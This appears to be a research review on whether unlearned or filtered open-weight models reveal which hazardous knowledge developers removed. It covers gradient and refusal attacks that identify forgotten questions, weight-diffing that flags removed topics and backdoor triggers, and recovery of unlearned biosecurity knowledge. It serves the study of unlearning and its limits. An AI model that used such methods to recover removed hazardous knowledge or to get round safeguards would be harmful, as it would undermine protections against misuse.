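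| Test | What the outsider needs | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | Nothing | 20% | 20% |
| GPT-4 reads the model's answers | Text | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Loss, the better of two tests | Probabilities | 22.7% | 20.7% |
| Size of the gradient | Weights | 40.5% | 34.6% |
| Gradient in the adapter against the rest | Weights, with a separate adapter | 99.0% | 99.0% |

A model's loss on a question is a poor clue to whether the question was unlearned, because a forgotten easy question can still have a lower loss than an untouched hard one. The gradient, which only someone with the weights can calculate, measures how sharply the loss would change if the weights were adjusted slightly. Deepak and colleagues suggest that unlearning raises a steep bump in the loss around the forgotten question but leaves the loss nearly flat around neighbouring questions, so the gradient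 can identify forgotten questions that the loss alone would miss.

The 99% result depends on how Deepak and colleagues did the unlearning. They left the original weights unchanged and trained a small set of extra weights called an adapter, and the outsider compared the gradient in the adapter with the gradient elsewhere. The outsider would have no separate adapter to examine if a developer merged it into the main weights before publishing, or used RMU, which edits the main weights directly. When the test used just the layers outside the adapter, it was right only 33% of the time, though that is still better than chance.

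The paper argues that adapters are standard practice, and that its results should extend to models without them because adapter size made little difference. But it also lists unlearning the full model as future work. For a typical open-weight release, a success rate of 33% to 41% among five candidates seems a safer guide than 99%.

With the adapter available, the attack barely weakened as the list grew. With 1,000 candidates, it was still right 98% of the time, while the loss test was never right. Deepak and colleagues then gave the outsider only the general scope of the RWKU dataset instead of a short list. The attack first picked the three public figures who looked most suspicious, then examined every question about them. It found the forgotten question among 2,878 possibilities in 27 of 30 models. A random guess would succeed about 0.03% of the time.

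Deepak and colleagues describe the attack as working without predefined candidates, but the right question was still among the 2,878 in the dataset. The attack can detect a forgotten question only if someone has already written it.

They remark in the abstract that such inferences may reveal "the internal policies of model creators". This is close to the worry about hazardous knowledge, but the experiments didn't test it, because the outsider only had to identify a question, not say why the developer removed it. A fact about an author could have been removed for copyright, privacy or some other reason. There would be much less doubt about the reason if the fact concerned a dangerous pathogen.

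Deepak and colleagues also found that more thorough unlearning left clearer traces, which they compare to the Streisand effect. When they trained eight models for longer, the forgotten question stood out increasingly from the other candidates. A developer who unlearns more thoroughly to stop people recovering the knowledge may make it easier to identify what was removed.

### How far the results carry over to hazardous knowledge

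The item-level experiments removed small, isolated facts. Deepak and colleagues trained each model against a single question over 600 passes, which concentrated the whole change on one point. Li and colleagues unlearned a body of scientific papers, which spread the change over much more material. A method that finds one concentrated change may not pick out individual facts within a widespread one.

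Neither Deepak and colleagues nor Au and colleagues tested RMU. A model unlearned with RMU tends to produce gibberish on hazardous questions, so an attack that looks for refusals might miss this, although gibberish is at least as conspicuous as a refusal. Tiwary and colleagues found that RMU exposed forgotten questions, but the questions were about fictional authors.

Refusals are also a much clearer clue when the subject is harmless, because a model has no ordinary reason to refuse to say where a novelist was born. Many safety-trained models refuse questions about weapons even when no knowledge has been removed from them, so Au and colleagues' attack would produce many false alarms on that subject. An outsider with open weights could try to train the refusals away first, but that might also remove the traces of unlearning.

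The attacks that identified questions or entities used models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, but many open-weight models are far larger. Chen and colleagues found that larger models show clearer traces. If that also holds at this finer level of detail, these results understate what an outsider could learn.

The biggest difference is that in every experiment that identified a topic or an item, the answer was already on a list the researchers supplied or among names the outsider could collect. How much this matters for hazards depends on the level of detail. A textbook's contents page would supply a reasonable list of topics, and an amateur could test a model on each. To list specific dangerous findings, a person would have to know about them already. They might still learn which ones the developer took seriously, so the attack could help a knowledgeable adversary rank the possibilities they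 had thought of, but it couldn't reveal new ones.

### Broad forget sets

Developers who remove hazardous knowledge usually want to remove a whole subject. *From Domains to Instances* (2026) calls this domain-level forgetting, which covers all knowledge tied to a subject such as Harry Potter. It distinguishes this from instance-level forgetting, which targets particular pieces of training data. The paper argues that an ideal forget set should include paraphrases and logical consequences of the original documents, even those that never appeared in the training data.

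A broad forget set is probably easier to detect. Deepak and colleagues measured how far the forgotten question scored above the best wrong candidate, and this margin grew about twentyfold when they removed 20 questions on a topic instead of just one. But 20 questions about one author is still a narrow set, and it is unknown whether the trend continues for thousands of documents.

It should also be less informative about any particular item, as in the example of the 64 topics. An adversary who identified every removed question without a mistake would still have to search them for the useful one.

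Paraphrases and refusals that spill over to related topics also make the removed content harder to identify. In Au and colleagues' PISTOL tests, the models also refused questions about neighbouring entities, and someone who asked all 18,216 possible questions still named the wrong pair in 11% of cases. A more selective attack overcame this by repeatedly testing the likeliest candidates, and Au and colleagues conclude that making a model refuse more widely is not enough to prevent such attacks. But their target was always one or two entities within a wider group that the model refused to discuss. If a developer has removed knowledge of the whole group, there is no narrower target to identify.

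An outsider might be able to rank topics within the removed domain if the developer targeted some more heavily than others. Longer training made forgotten questions stand out more in Deepak and colleagues' experiments, so a topic that fills much of the forget set might leave a stronger trace than one that appears only once or twice. None of these experiments tested this.

### The missing blind test

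In the experiments that did use hazardous knowledge, the testers knew the subject in advance. Chen and colleagues had the WMDP questions, as did Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), who asked in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* whether unlearned models still contain the removed knowledge. Li and colleagues had found little of it left in RMU's activations, but their classifiers only had to choose among fixed answers, and unlearning can disrupt that choice while leaving the information in place.

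Reisizadeh and colleagues instead trained a decoder at each layer to write out full answers. They recovered substantial information from models unlearned on WMDP, on TOFU and on a collection of news and books, even where the models' ordinary output suggested that the unlearning had worked. An adversary who learns of a dangerous topic may therefore be able to get some of the content from the unlearned model itself. But they trained the decoders on part of the forget set with its correct answers, which an adversary who had just discovered the topic would not have.

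No published experiment appears to have asked testers to identify a hazardous subject missing from an unlearned model without already knowing what it was. Such a test would need several models, each missing a different subject, and some missing nothing, so that testers could be wrong. The testers would also have to write their own list of candidates. Researchers could use proxy knowledge, as Li and colleagues did with WMDP, and score separately whether testers found the domain, the topic and the item.

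## What experiments comparing model versions add

A model can lack knowledge for reasons other than unlearning, so an outsider with only the unlearned model has to work out what caused a gap. An outsider who also has the base model can ask both models the same questions. If the base model answers well and the unlearned model fails, the knowledge disappeared between the two versions.

### Why two versions reveal more than one

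Unlearning leaves most of a model unchanged, so comparing the model before and after unlearning mainly shows what the developer changed. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) defines unlearned knowledge as information about a subject that is present in the base model and absent from the unlearned one. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, liken comparing models to version control in software, which shows programmers what changed so that they don't have to reread the whole program.

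Within a single layer the subtraction is exact. The layer multiplies the incoming activations, a, by a grid of weights, W. If unlearning changes the weights to W′, then for the same activations

change in output = W′a − Wa = (W′ − W)a

Subtracting the original model's weights from the unlearned model's isolates the changes the developer made. Because only those changes can make the two models respond differently to the same text, text that produces a large difference in output is a clue to what the developer wanted to alter, although unlearning also affects related subjects.

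Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-View Inference Attack*, measure how much the second version adds when someone wants to know whether a record was in a model's training data:

gain = information from both versions − information from one version

They prove that the gain is positive exactly when unlearning changes the model's behaviour differently on training records than on unseen records. They studied image classifiers and the records a developer had kept, but similar reasoning applies to removed knowledge, because unlearning is meant to change answers about hazardous subjects more than answers about harmless ones. A comparison could reveal nothing about which subjects are hazardous only if both kinds of answer changed equally, in which case the unlearning would have failed.

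### From deleted records to deleted texts

Research comparing model versions began with studies of privacy in much simpler models. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) examines classifiers, which sort records or images into categories. In the paper's attack, an outsider has one record, such as a patient's, and tries to find out whether the developer trained on it and later deleted it. The outsider submits the record to the versions from before and after unlearning, then compares their confidence scores using a second classifier, trained on practice models whose deletions are known.

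On decision trees, a type of classifier, this attack scored 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The usual attack, on the original model alone, scored close to 0.5. Training records were therefore hard to detect from the original model, and deleting one exposed it. Careless removal can't explain the result, since the paper's standard method is to retrain the model from scratch without the record.

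Some defences worked: showing only the predicted category, flattening the confidence scores, and training with differential privacy, which adds noise to hide the influence of any single record. The first two would do little for an open-weight model, because anyone with the weights can calculate the original scores. Differential privacy would still apply, but it protects individual records, so it is a poor fit for a forget set of thousands of documents on one subject.

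In *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2025) list attacks that need only the models' predicted categories, attacks that rebuild deleted data from the original and unlearned weights, and attacks on language models. They also tested existing defences, which generally lacked robustness.

Du, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning*, extended the comparison to language models. A model's loss on a text tends to rise when a developer unlearns that text, but stays about the same on a text the model never saw. Du and colleagues used this difference to recognise removed texts. Using the weights from before and after unlearning, they also reconstructed removed texts, with more than 80% accuracy in some tests. Unlike the item-level attacks on single models, reconstruction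 doesn't require the outsider to already have the right text on a list. But Du and colleagues considered deleting one person's data at their request, which is a far smaller change than removing a field of biology.

### Finding removed topics in the weights

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, compared a model that had unlearned hazardous knowledge with its base model. They subtracted the base model's weights from the altered model's and found the directions in which the difference was greatest. They then ran ordinary conversations through the altered model to measure how strongly its activations normally aligned with those directions, and flagged any text for which the alignment fell outside that range. They needed none of the data used in the alteration, because the directions came from the weights alone.

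They tested three published models. One was Eldan and Russinovich's model that had unlearned Harry Potter, and another was Zephyr-7B after RMU had removed hazardous biology and cybersecurity. The third was a "circuit breaker" version of Llama 3 8B, which its developers had trained to derail its own internal activations on harmful content. These are the shares of text that the method flagged:

| Model | Prompts on removed content | Ordinary chats (false alarms) | General exam questions (false alarms) |
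|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 86% | 1.79% | 0.72% |
| Zephyr-7B with RMU | 34% | 0.74% | 0.72% |
| Circuit breaker | 89% | 0.90% | 0.91% |

The model that had unlearned hazardous knowledge was by far the hardest to flag. The cause is unclear. Redirecting activations can't fully explain it, because the circuit breaker does that too. Perhaps questions about hazardous biology resemble ordinary science questions more closely than requests for help with a crime resemble ordinary requests, but nobody has tested this.

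A rate of 34% would be poor for a guard who has to catch every hazardous question, but it is much more useful to an outsider mapping the gaps in a model, who can ask many questions about each subject. A hundred questions on removed content would produce about 34 flags, while a hundred ordinary chats would produce about one. The ratio between the two rates is roughly 46 to 1, almost the same as for the Harry Potter model (48 to 1) and well above the careful developer's 9 to 1 in the worked example.

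That ratio overstates how well the method works, because ordinary chats are easy to tell apart from hazardous questions. RMU also damaged the model's knowledge of harmless virology, and Zhong and Raghunathan don't report a false alarm rate for harmless questions in that field. If those questions were flagged nearly as often as hazardous ones, the comparison would identify the field but not the dangerous topics within it.

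For the tests in the table, Zhong and Raghunathan first filtered the removed subject out of the ordinary chats, which an outsider couldn't do without knowing the subject. They therefore also ran an open-ended audit, in which they put 50,000 unfiltered conversations from two public collections through each model and examined those with the most extreme readings. Removed topics appeared among these. For the Harry Potter model, 94 of the extreme conversations mentioned the books by name, compared with two for the RMU model and four for the circuit breaker. One of the RMU model's extreme conversations was a news article about a mosquito-borne virus, to which the model had replied with gibberish.

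The clues to what had been unlearned were much weaker for hazardous knowledge than for Harry Potter. The word "virus" appeared in 30 of the RMU model's extreme conversations, compared with 11 for the Harry Potter model and 18 for the circuit breaker model, but "cooking" appeared in 79 of the RMU model's. Words for software vulnerabilities appeared in 18, barely more than the Harry Potter model's 16, although RMU had also removed hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Zhong and Raghunathan warn that keyword counts are noisy, and they already knew what each model had unlearned when they read the results. Still, someone who read the gibberish replies would have had good reason to suspect that the model had unlearned something about biology.

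The audit can find only topics that occur in the conversations searched. People discuss viruses often enough for the domain to appear, but they rarely mention an obscure line of research. An outsider could search scientific papers instead, which might identify more specific topics.

This method works much less reliably without the base model's weights. Zhong and Raghunathan tested it on five models with backdoors, hidden phrases that switch off safety training. When they subtracted the base model's weights, they flagged at least 98% of the prompts containing the phrase in every model, with false alarms below 1%. Without the subtraction, they flagged every such prompt in two models but only 6% to 41% in the other three, even though they allowed false alarms on about 10% of ordinary chats.

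### Identifying individual concepts

The most detailed results come from image generators. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* assumes an outsider who has the public base weights, the edited weights and a list of ordinary words that includes the erased concepts, but doesn't know which unlearning method the developer used or how many concepts it erased. In most of the tests, which covered image and video generators, the attack identified the exact set of erased objects every time. For two unlearning methods, it did so even when the developer had erased 20 objects together.

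In the paper's tests, comparing weights also revealed more of the erased objects than comparing pictures did. Five random guesses from a list of 1,000 names would find, on average, 0.5% of the five erased objects. Generating pictures with both versions and looking for changes found between 16% and 52%, depending on the unlearning method, even when the outsider knew that there were five. Comparing the weights found all five. Unlearning one object also alters pictures of related objects, and the weights made it easier to distinguish the target from objects affected incidentally.

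This identifies individual items, but they are everyday objects with short names. An image generator turns words into pictures, so a change in its weights can often be matched to a word. A dangerous finding in biology may have no single name, and may consist of a relation between facts that are harmless separately. The right answer was again on the list, and a list of ordinary words is far easier to obtain than a list of dangerous findings.

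Most evidence that comparing versions of a language model can reveal a topic comes from models taught something new. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) examined 33 test models, none of them unlearned. Researchers had trained 20 on false facts, six on bad advice, six to play a guessing game with a secret word, and one to express a preference for cats.

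Minder and colleagues fed each model and its base web text unrelated to the training and compared the activations on the first few words. The differences still carried traces of the training subject. An AI agent that received these traces and could put up to five questions to both versions identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that could put 50 questions to both versions, but had no access to the activations, did so for 39%. The agent with the traces gave a largely complete description of the training for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the other agent. Being able to question both versions was therefore much less useful than having their weights.

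Unlearning probably leaves weaker traces than other narrow fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on cake recipes leans towards cakes, and an outsider can detect this. RMU instead pushes activations on hazardous text in a random direction, which doesn't correspond to any topic. Minder and colleagues also found that the traces faded when the training included unrelated text. When narrow and unrelated text were mixed in equal amounts, no agent's average grade was higher than the grade for naming the core topic. RMU similarly trains on Wikipedia text alongside the forget set. Broad chat-assistant training left little or no trace, which suggests that a narrow forget set would be easier to identify than a broad one.

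### Four release patterns

How much an outsider can learn depends on what else the developer, or anyone else, has published. This table compares four common situations, judged by the experiments so far:

| What is public | That something was removed | Domain | Topic | Item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned model alone | Yes | Probably | From a list of candidates | From a list of candidates |
| Unlearned model and its base | Yes | Yes | Plausible, but untested for hazards | Shown for image generators, from a word list |
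| Later version that has lost knowledge | Usually | Yes, if scores fall | Possible if the versions are closely related | Shown only for small sets of data |
| Filtered model with no unfiltered twin | Hard to establish | Probably | Weak evidence | No evidence |

When the unlearned model stands alone, anything finer than the domain has so far required candidates to test.

Comparing the unlearned model with its base model removes most of the doubt about which domain was unlearned. An outsider can confirm that the base model had the knowledge and see which subjects the weight changes affect most. Nobody has shown that this comparison can identify a specific hazardous topic within biology, although the results from image generators make that plausible when the forget set consists of a few narrow topics.

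A developer might also publish a general model and then leave a hazardous subject out of its successor. The versions would usually differ in many other ways, which makes the removal harder to see, but some evidence suggests that it can remain visible. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that their attack still worked when a developer deleted some records and added others at the same time. Minder and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the immediate predecessor with an older version from before chat training.

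Even perfect removal can help an outsider recover the removed text if the earlier version is available. In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on a dataset, then repeated the fine-tuning from the same starting point with a tenth of the data left out, so the later models had never been trained on that tenth. An outsider with half of a missing WMDP passage could recover the exact remainder more often with both versions than with the earlier one alone (19% against 7% for the small model Phi-1.5, and 7.5% against 5% for Llama2-7B). Because the outsider needed half of the passage to begin with, the experiment did not test whether comparing versions can reveal an unknown topic.

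If the successor has a different architecture, its weights don't correspond to the old model's, so an outsider can't subtract them but can still compare exam scores. New models usually improve on old ones across most subjects, so a model that does better in chemistry, history and law but much worse in one part of biology would stand out. The outsider would learn the domain of the unlearned knowledge, and perhaps the topic if the exam had enough questions on each topic.

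A model trained on filtered data from the start reveals the least about what its developers consider hazardous, because it has no side effects of unlearning and no earlier version to compare it with. If someone also publishes a version trained without the filtering, as Deep Ignorance did, outsiders can compare the two models' answers and distinguish deliberate gaps from those caused by a shortage of training text.

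An outsider who doesn't have a version of the model without unlearning could compare it with another company's model. Jiralerspong and Bricken developed a way to compare the internal activations of models with different architectures. They found features that promote the Chinese Communist Party's positions in a Qwen model, features that promote American exceptionalism in a Llama model, and a mechanism for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. These are differences in behaviour, not missing knowledge. Two companies' models also differ in many ways unrelated to hazards, so a gap between them would be much weaker evidence of a deliberate choice than a gap between a model and its own base.

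### The two-sided role of a public base model

If the base model is already public, there is a weaker case that releasing its unlearned version does new harm, because the knowledge was already available. Almost all the additional harm would have to come from showing which knowledge the developers consider hazardous.

But having the base model also makes it easier to tell what the developer removed. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* gives the example of a company that erases a few people's faces from an image generator to protect their privacy. Comparing the two versions shows whom the company chose to protect. The base model alone doesn't, because it can generate images of those people and many others. Likewise, a base language model can produce text on thousands of scientific topics without revealing which ones experts found alarming.

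An adversary can then get content on whatever topic the comparison identifies from the base model, without looking elsewhere. Some of the removed knowledge may also be recoverable from the unlearned version. Zhong and Raghunathan restored much of the RMU model's biosecurity score using the same directions they had used to identify the removed content.

Whether a public base model does more to weaken or strengthen the worry depends mostly on how much detail comparing the versions reveals. In the earlier example, where public lists narrow 64 topics to eight, a version pair that reveals only the domain doesn't help the adversary narrow them further. If it reveals three of the eight, including the useful one, the average number of tries falls from 4.5 to 2, and the adversary can start by asking the base model about all three. For hazardous knowledge in language models, the experiments have identified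 only the domain. On that evidence, the public base model weakens the worry more than it strengthens it, but a method that worked as well on scientific topics as on pictures of everyday objects would reverse this.

What an adversary gains also depends on the quality of the base model. A small one such as Zephyr-7B might be useful mainly for comparison with the unlearned version, to identify more precisely which topic the developers consider hazardous. The adversary might then ask a more capable model about that topic.

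### The comparison with software patches

Software companies face a similar problem when they fix a security flaw. Anyone who compares the fixed program with the old one can find what changed and then attack computers still running the old version. Companies publish the fix anyway because it protects every customer who installs it.

An unlearned model resembles a software patch in what it reveals, but it offers much less protection. People who install a patch protect their own computers from the flaw. The people at risk from hazardous knowledge are the possible victims of an attack, and they are no safer when a stranger downloads the unlearned model, because an adversary can download the base model instead. Offering the unlearned model as a chat service has some benefit, since users can't easily get the removed knowledge there, but a company can do this without publishing the weights.

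The knowledge in a base model also stays just as useful to an adversary no matter how many other people switch to the unlearned version. A software flaw, by contrast, becomes less useful to attackers as more customers install the repair, and eventually few vulnerable computers may be left.

A patch is more dangerous than a version pair in one respect, because it can lead an attacker straight to a flaw they can exploit within days, whereas the name of a hazardous topic only starts them on a long and difficult project. A version pair therefore probably helps each attacker less, but a developer can't justify that smaller risk by pointing to the people who install the new version.

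A developer reveals less by releasing an unlearned model if it has never published the base model. It is like a company that fixes a flaw before selling a program. No customer runs the vulnerable version, and attackers have no old copy to compare with the new one. The unlearning withholds knowledge that people could otherwise have downloaded, and outsiders have only the weaker signal from a single model.

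## What developers and governments already publish about hazardous knowledge

Outsiders can often learn what a developer considers hazardous from published documents, without experimenting on an unlearned model. Governments publish lists of controlled materials, and AI companies and researchers publish their safety policies and tests. If these documents already identify the hazardous knowledge, releasing an unlearned model reveals little more, because removing knowledge that is already on a public list does not shorten an adversary's search. The documents vary widely in detail.

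### Official lists and company policies

The United States restricts exports with military uses under two sets of public regulations, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations and the Export Administration Regulations. They list weapons, organisms, toxins and equipment that a company may need a licence to send abroad. Some entries are single organisms, and an unlearned model is unlikely to reveal anything more specific. But officials wrote the lists for exporters. The lists are long, don't rank their entries by danger, and give little idea of which published research on a listed organism would worry an expert.

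AI companies describe hazards by what a model could help someone do. OpenAI counts a model as "High" capability in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). Anthropic tightened its protections for Claude Opus 4 the same year, saying it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues quote this statement in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), along with a warning from Google DeepMind that a later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro might reach a similar level. The companies reveal the domain and the kind of person they worry about, but not the specific topics.

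Developers also disclose which domain they consider hazardous when they restrict access. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites organisations to apply for fuller use of its models in the life sciences, and explains that someone could misuse the same abilities to cause biological harm. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, is more specific, describing kinds of tools that someone might misuse, including some that guide vaccine development. NTI could hardly avoid this, since people can't control access to hazardous tools without agreeing on which tools are hazardous.

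### WMDP's questions

WMDP is far more detailed, with 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The biology questions fall into six topic categories, one of which covers past biological weapons and terrorism. Li and colleagues based the categories on the stages of an attack, and chose areas that would show which kinds of biological information a model should not spread. They therefore deliberately published much of what an unlearned model might reveal.

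They also published some of the expert prioritisation that Bostrom warned about. They name the broad class of pathogen they think poses most of the emerging risk, and include a research area they consider a growing danger despite its important medical uses. Making these judgements would be harder for an amateur than looking up a list of known weapons.

Li and colleagues released WMDP openly to give outside researchers a shared way to measure whether unlearning worked. Researchers had lacked one because companies and governments kept most of their tests for hazardous knowledge private.

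Several checks limited what went into the public version. Li and colleagues immediately dropped any question that subject experts flagged as sensitive. Most of the concern was about biology and chemistry, so two more experts reviewed every question in those fields. Lawyers then helped check the whole benchmark against the export regulations. Li and colleagues say they also left out material on one stage of a biological attack. For cybersecurity, they published the search terms they used to collect the forget set and the instructions they gave the language model that rated each passage. They did not publish the keywords they used to separate hazardous biology papers from ordinary ones.

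Experts have also publicly revised some of their judgments about which knowledge is hazardous. Li and colleagues announced 4,157 questions in March 2024. The following month they removed some of the biology questions because these had too little potential for misuse, and thanked people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI for their help. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, reproduces their note explaining the change. The biology section shrank from 1,520 questions to 1,273, and one category lost a third of its questions.

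Anyone who kept the first version can compare it with the second and see which questions the reviewers thought harmless enough to drop. This is like comparing two versions of a model, but it takes no technical skill. However, the dropped questions are the ones of less concern, so the comparison helps an adversary only by ruling things out.

### The biology forget corpus

WMDP's biology forget set contains 24,453 scientific papers, all from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research. The set therefore contains no secret documents, but it adds information by selecting fewer than one in a thousand of the more than 30 million papers PubMed covers.

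Researchers have to apply for the biology set through a form from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped to create WMDP. The form asks for the applicant's name, institution and collaborators, and forbids sharing the papers with anyone else. SecureBio tells applicants to write in if they haven't received the papers within 24 hours, which suggests that the checks are brief. In June 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *WMDP Benchmark* page on Hugging Face showed 565 downloads of the set. Some may be repeats, but many people probably have a copy.

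The application process does little to hide which topics experts consider hazardous. Anyone can read the 1,273 questions, whose subjects should largely match those of the papers they are based on. The papers could reveal finer detail, since there are about 19 for every question. A language model could sort them by subject much faster than a person, who would need about 12 years of full-time work to read them at one an hour.

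The restriction is more useful for keeping ready-made training data from people who want to restore hazardous knowledge to a model. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a shortage of good data may be the main obstacle to this, and note that WMDP cost more than $200,000 to produce. In Bostrom's terms, the restriction mainly addresses a data hazard and has much less effect on the attention hazard.

Researchers still rely on WMDP's forget sets. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) uses them to test a new unlearning method. The knowledge removed from a model in this way reflects the judgement of WMDP's makers rather than that of the researchers.

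### A blocklist made from the corpus

O'Brien and colleagues used the biology papers to filter a model's training data. Their team came from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They had a language model extract specialist terms from 15,231 of the papers, then check whether each term on its own was relevant to biological risk. They discarded terms that were too common in ordinary biology papers, which left a blocklist of 6,178 terms.

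Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms. This came to 8.42% of the pretraining documents, or about 34.5 million out of 410 million. In weaker versions, a second program judged each flagged document, and the filter removed only those that scored above a chosen threshold. O'Brien and colleagues trained separate models on the different versions of the data, each with 6.9 billion parameters. These are the results for three of them:

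| Filter | Pretraining documents removed | WMDP biology score | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Weakest | 0.94% | 29.4% | 44.1% |
| Strong | 8.42% | 24.4% | 43.2% |

The biology score comes from a version of the test in which the model doesn't see the four options together, and guessing would score 25%. The strong filter therefore lowered the model's score to the level of guessing. The weakest filter achieved more than half of that drop while removing about a ninth as many documents.

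EleutherAI has made nearly everything from its *Deep Ignorance* project public. In March 2026 the project's Hugging Face collection included the unfiltered model, the filtered models and all the unfiltered training data. The filtering code is also available. In August 2026 the page for *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* still offered that model for download as one of a series of 18. It also listed the models' scores, so readers could see which domain the filtered models lack without running an experiment. The models differ only in their safeguards, which makes them almost ideal for the comparisons between versions that researchers have tried elsewhere, and EleutherAI suggests using them for this.

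### What withholding the documents achieved

O'Brien and colleagues write that, out of caution, they are not releasing one item, their "dataset of filtered pretraining data". This could mean the documents they removed or the ones they kept. The difference matters little because the complete data are public, so anyone with one set could find the other by removing that set from the whole. Neither set was in the collection in March 2026.

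The documents removed by the strong filter would reveal little about which topics in biology are most dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues designed the filter to miss as little as possible, accepting many false alarms. In their test on labelled documents, mostly biology papers and rewritten versions of them, it flagged 98% of the documents that contained proxy knowledge, but only 58% of the documents it flagged contained any. These figures imply that it also flagged about 53% of the documents without proxy knowledge.

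The ratio of 98% to 53% is about 1.8 to 1, the same as for the broad developer in the worked example, whose removals were weak evidence of danger. The filter flagged only about 8% of documents across all the pretraining data, and the ratio of 98% to 8% is about 12 to 1. The removed documents would therefore clearly indicate biomedical research in general, but only weakly indicate any particular topic within it. The blocklist is similarly broad. O'Brien and colleagues print a random sample of 100 of its terms, and many are routine vocabulary in virology and immunology laboratories.

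Most of the withheld documents are probably harmless. A language model reviewed about 75,000 web documents flagged by the blocklist and judged that only 11% contained proxy knowledge. The documents that the weakest filter removed would be more informative, since there are about 3.9 million of them and a program trained to recognise proxy knowledge selected them.

Withholding the documents probably did little to stop a capable team. Anyone with the full blocklist could use it to recover the documents the strong filter removed from the public data, and anyone with WMDP's papers could draw up a similar list. Withholding the documents did deny casual users a ready-made collection of training material, though most of it would have been useless to them.

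EleutherAI explains why it could publish so much in a blog post titled *Deep Ignorance*, like the paper it accompanies. The knowledge it removed was only a proxy for dangerous knowledge, so the researchers could be "relatively transparent" about their data and results. This is a good argument for publishing the content but a weaker one for revealing which content was selected for removal, because WMDP's proxies lie close to real hazards. Someone who knows which proxies a developer removed therefore knows roughly where to look for the hazards.

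O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't try to decide where the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable knowledge should lie, and simply adopted the one already published in WMDP. Their openness therefore revealed little that wasn't already public. A developer that consulted its own experts and drew a different boundary would be disclosing new information.

### Developers who name only the domain

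Companies disclose much less about their filtering. OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI report that the company filtered the models' pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. It reused filters from GPT-4o, an earlier model, and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues don't say which topics the filters targeted or how many documents they removed.

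Outsiders would have struggled to tell from gpt-oss's behaviour that OpenAI had halved its biology data. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data the company had not reduced in this way. The two did about equally well on biology tests after the same training to stop refusing. OpenAI's announcement therefore revealed more about the reduction than the scores did. The comparison can't show whether the hazard filters left a gap in gpt-oss's knowledge, since OpenAI may have used similar filters for o4-mini.

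O'Brien and colleagues also found that several leading developers, including Meta and Anthropic, had mentioned filtering harmful content from their pretraining data, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how well it worked. O'Brien writes in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a series of brief online posts, that developers of open-source models have published little about filtering.

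EleutherAI points out that companies have commercial reasons to keep their training data secret, and that disclosure could expose them to copyright lawsuits. Their silence about their filters is therefore not evidence that the lists are dangerous, since a company might say nothing even if its filters matched WMDP exactly. The reason for a company's silence is unclear both to adversaries and to anyone trying to work out how much its forget set would reveal.

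Developers of biological models are more open about what they exclude. These models learn from DNA and protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and some, such as Evo 2, have open weights. According to Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, developers try to prevent misuse by removing data on dangerous pathogens before training. Announcing an exclusion identifies the domain and perhaps a broad class of organisms within it. If a developer excludes the whole class, the announcement doesn't single out any organism as especially dangerous.

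But the exclusion may not work. Princeton CITP describes research in which harmful knowledge persisted in such models despite filtering, and common techniques could recover it. The announcement may then point to content that is still in the model.

Access controls can reveal more specific information than announcements do. *Request for Research Access*, a form on the website of the biomedical research organisation Biohub, invites scientists to apply if they want to work with "restricted keywords or sequences" on its platform. The form doesn't list them, but if the platform blocks a user who enters a restricted keyword, the user learns that it is restricted. The user would have to think of the keyword first, as in the experiments that identified individual unlearned facts.

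### What refusals already show

Most commercial chatbots also reveal something about what their developers consider hazardous whenever they refuse a request. Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss on several sets of biology questions before training it to stop refusing. One set was openly hazardous, and the model scored zero because it refused to answer. It seldom refused questions in the other sets, which were mostly harmless proxies. Anyone who asked enough questions could work out roughly what OpenAI considered too hazardous for the model to answer.

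Finding the topics a developer considers hazardous might not even require a starting list. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager et al., 2025) presents an automated search for topics that a model refuses to discuss. Researchers use such searches to uncover censorship and other hidden policies, but the same approach could show which scientific topics a company treats as dangerous.

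A company that trains its chatbot to refuse questions on a hazardous topic has already shown users that it considers the topic sensitive, whether the model is open or closed. Such refusals weaken the case that an unlearned model reveals anything new.

Unlearning can reveal which facts a developer considers too dangerous for any user, while refusals show only which requests it considers harmful. A refusal usually depends on what the user seems to want, so a model may refuse to help with a weapon but explain the underlying biology to a student. The gpt-oss results fit this pattern, since the model answered most of the proxy questions. Unlearning on WMDP aims to remove the answers to such questions, whoever asks them.

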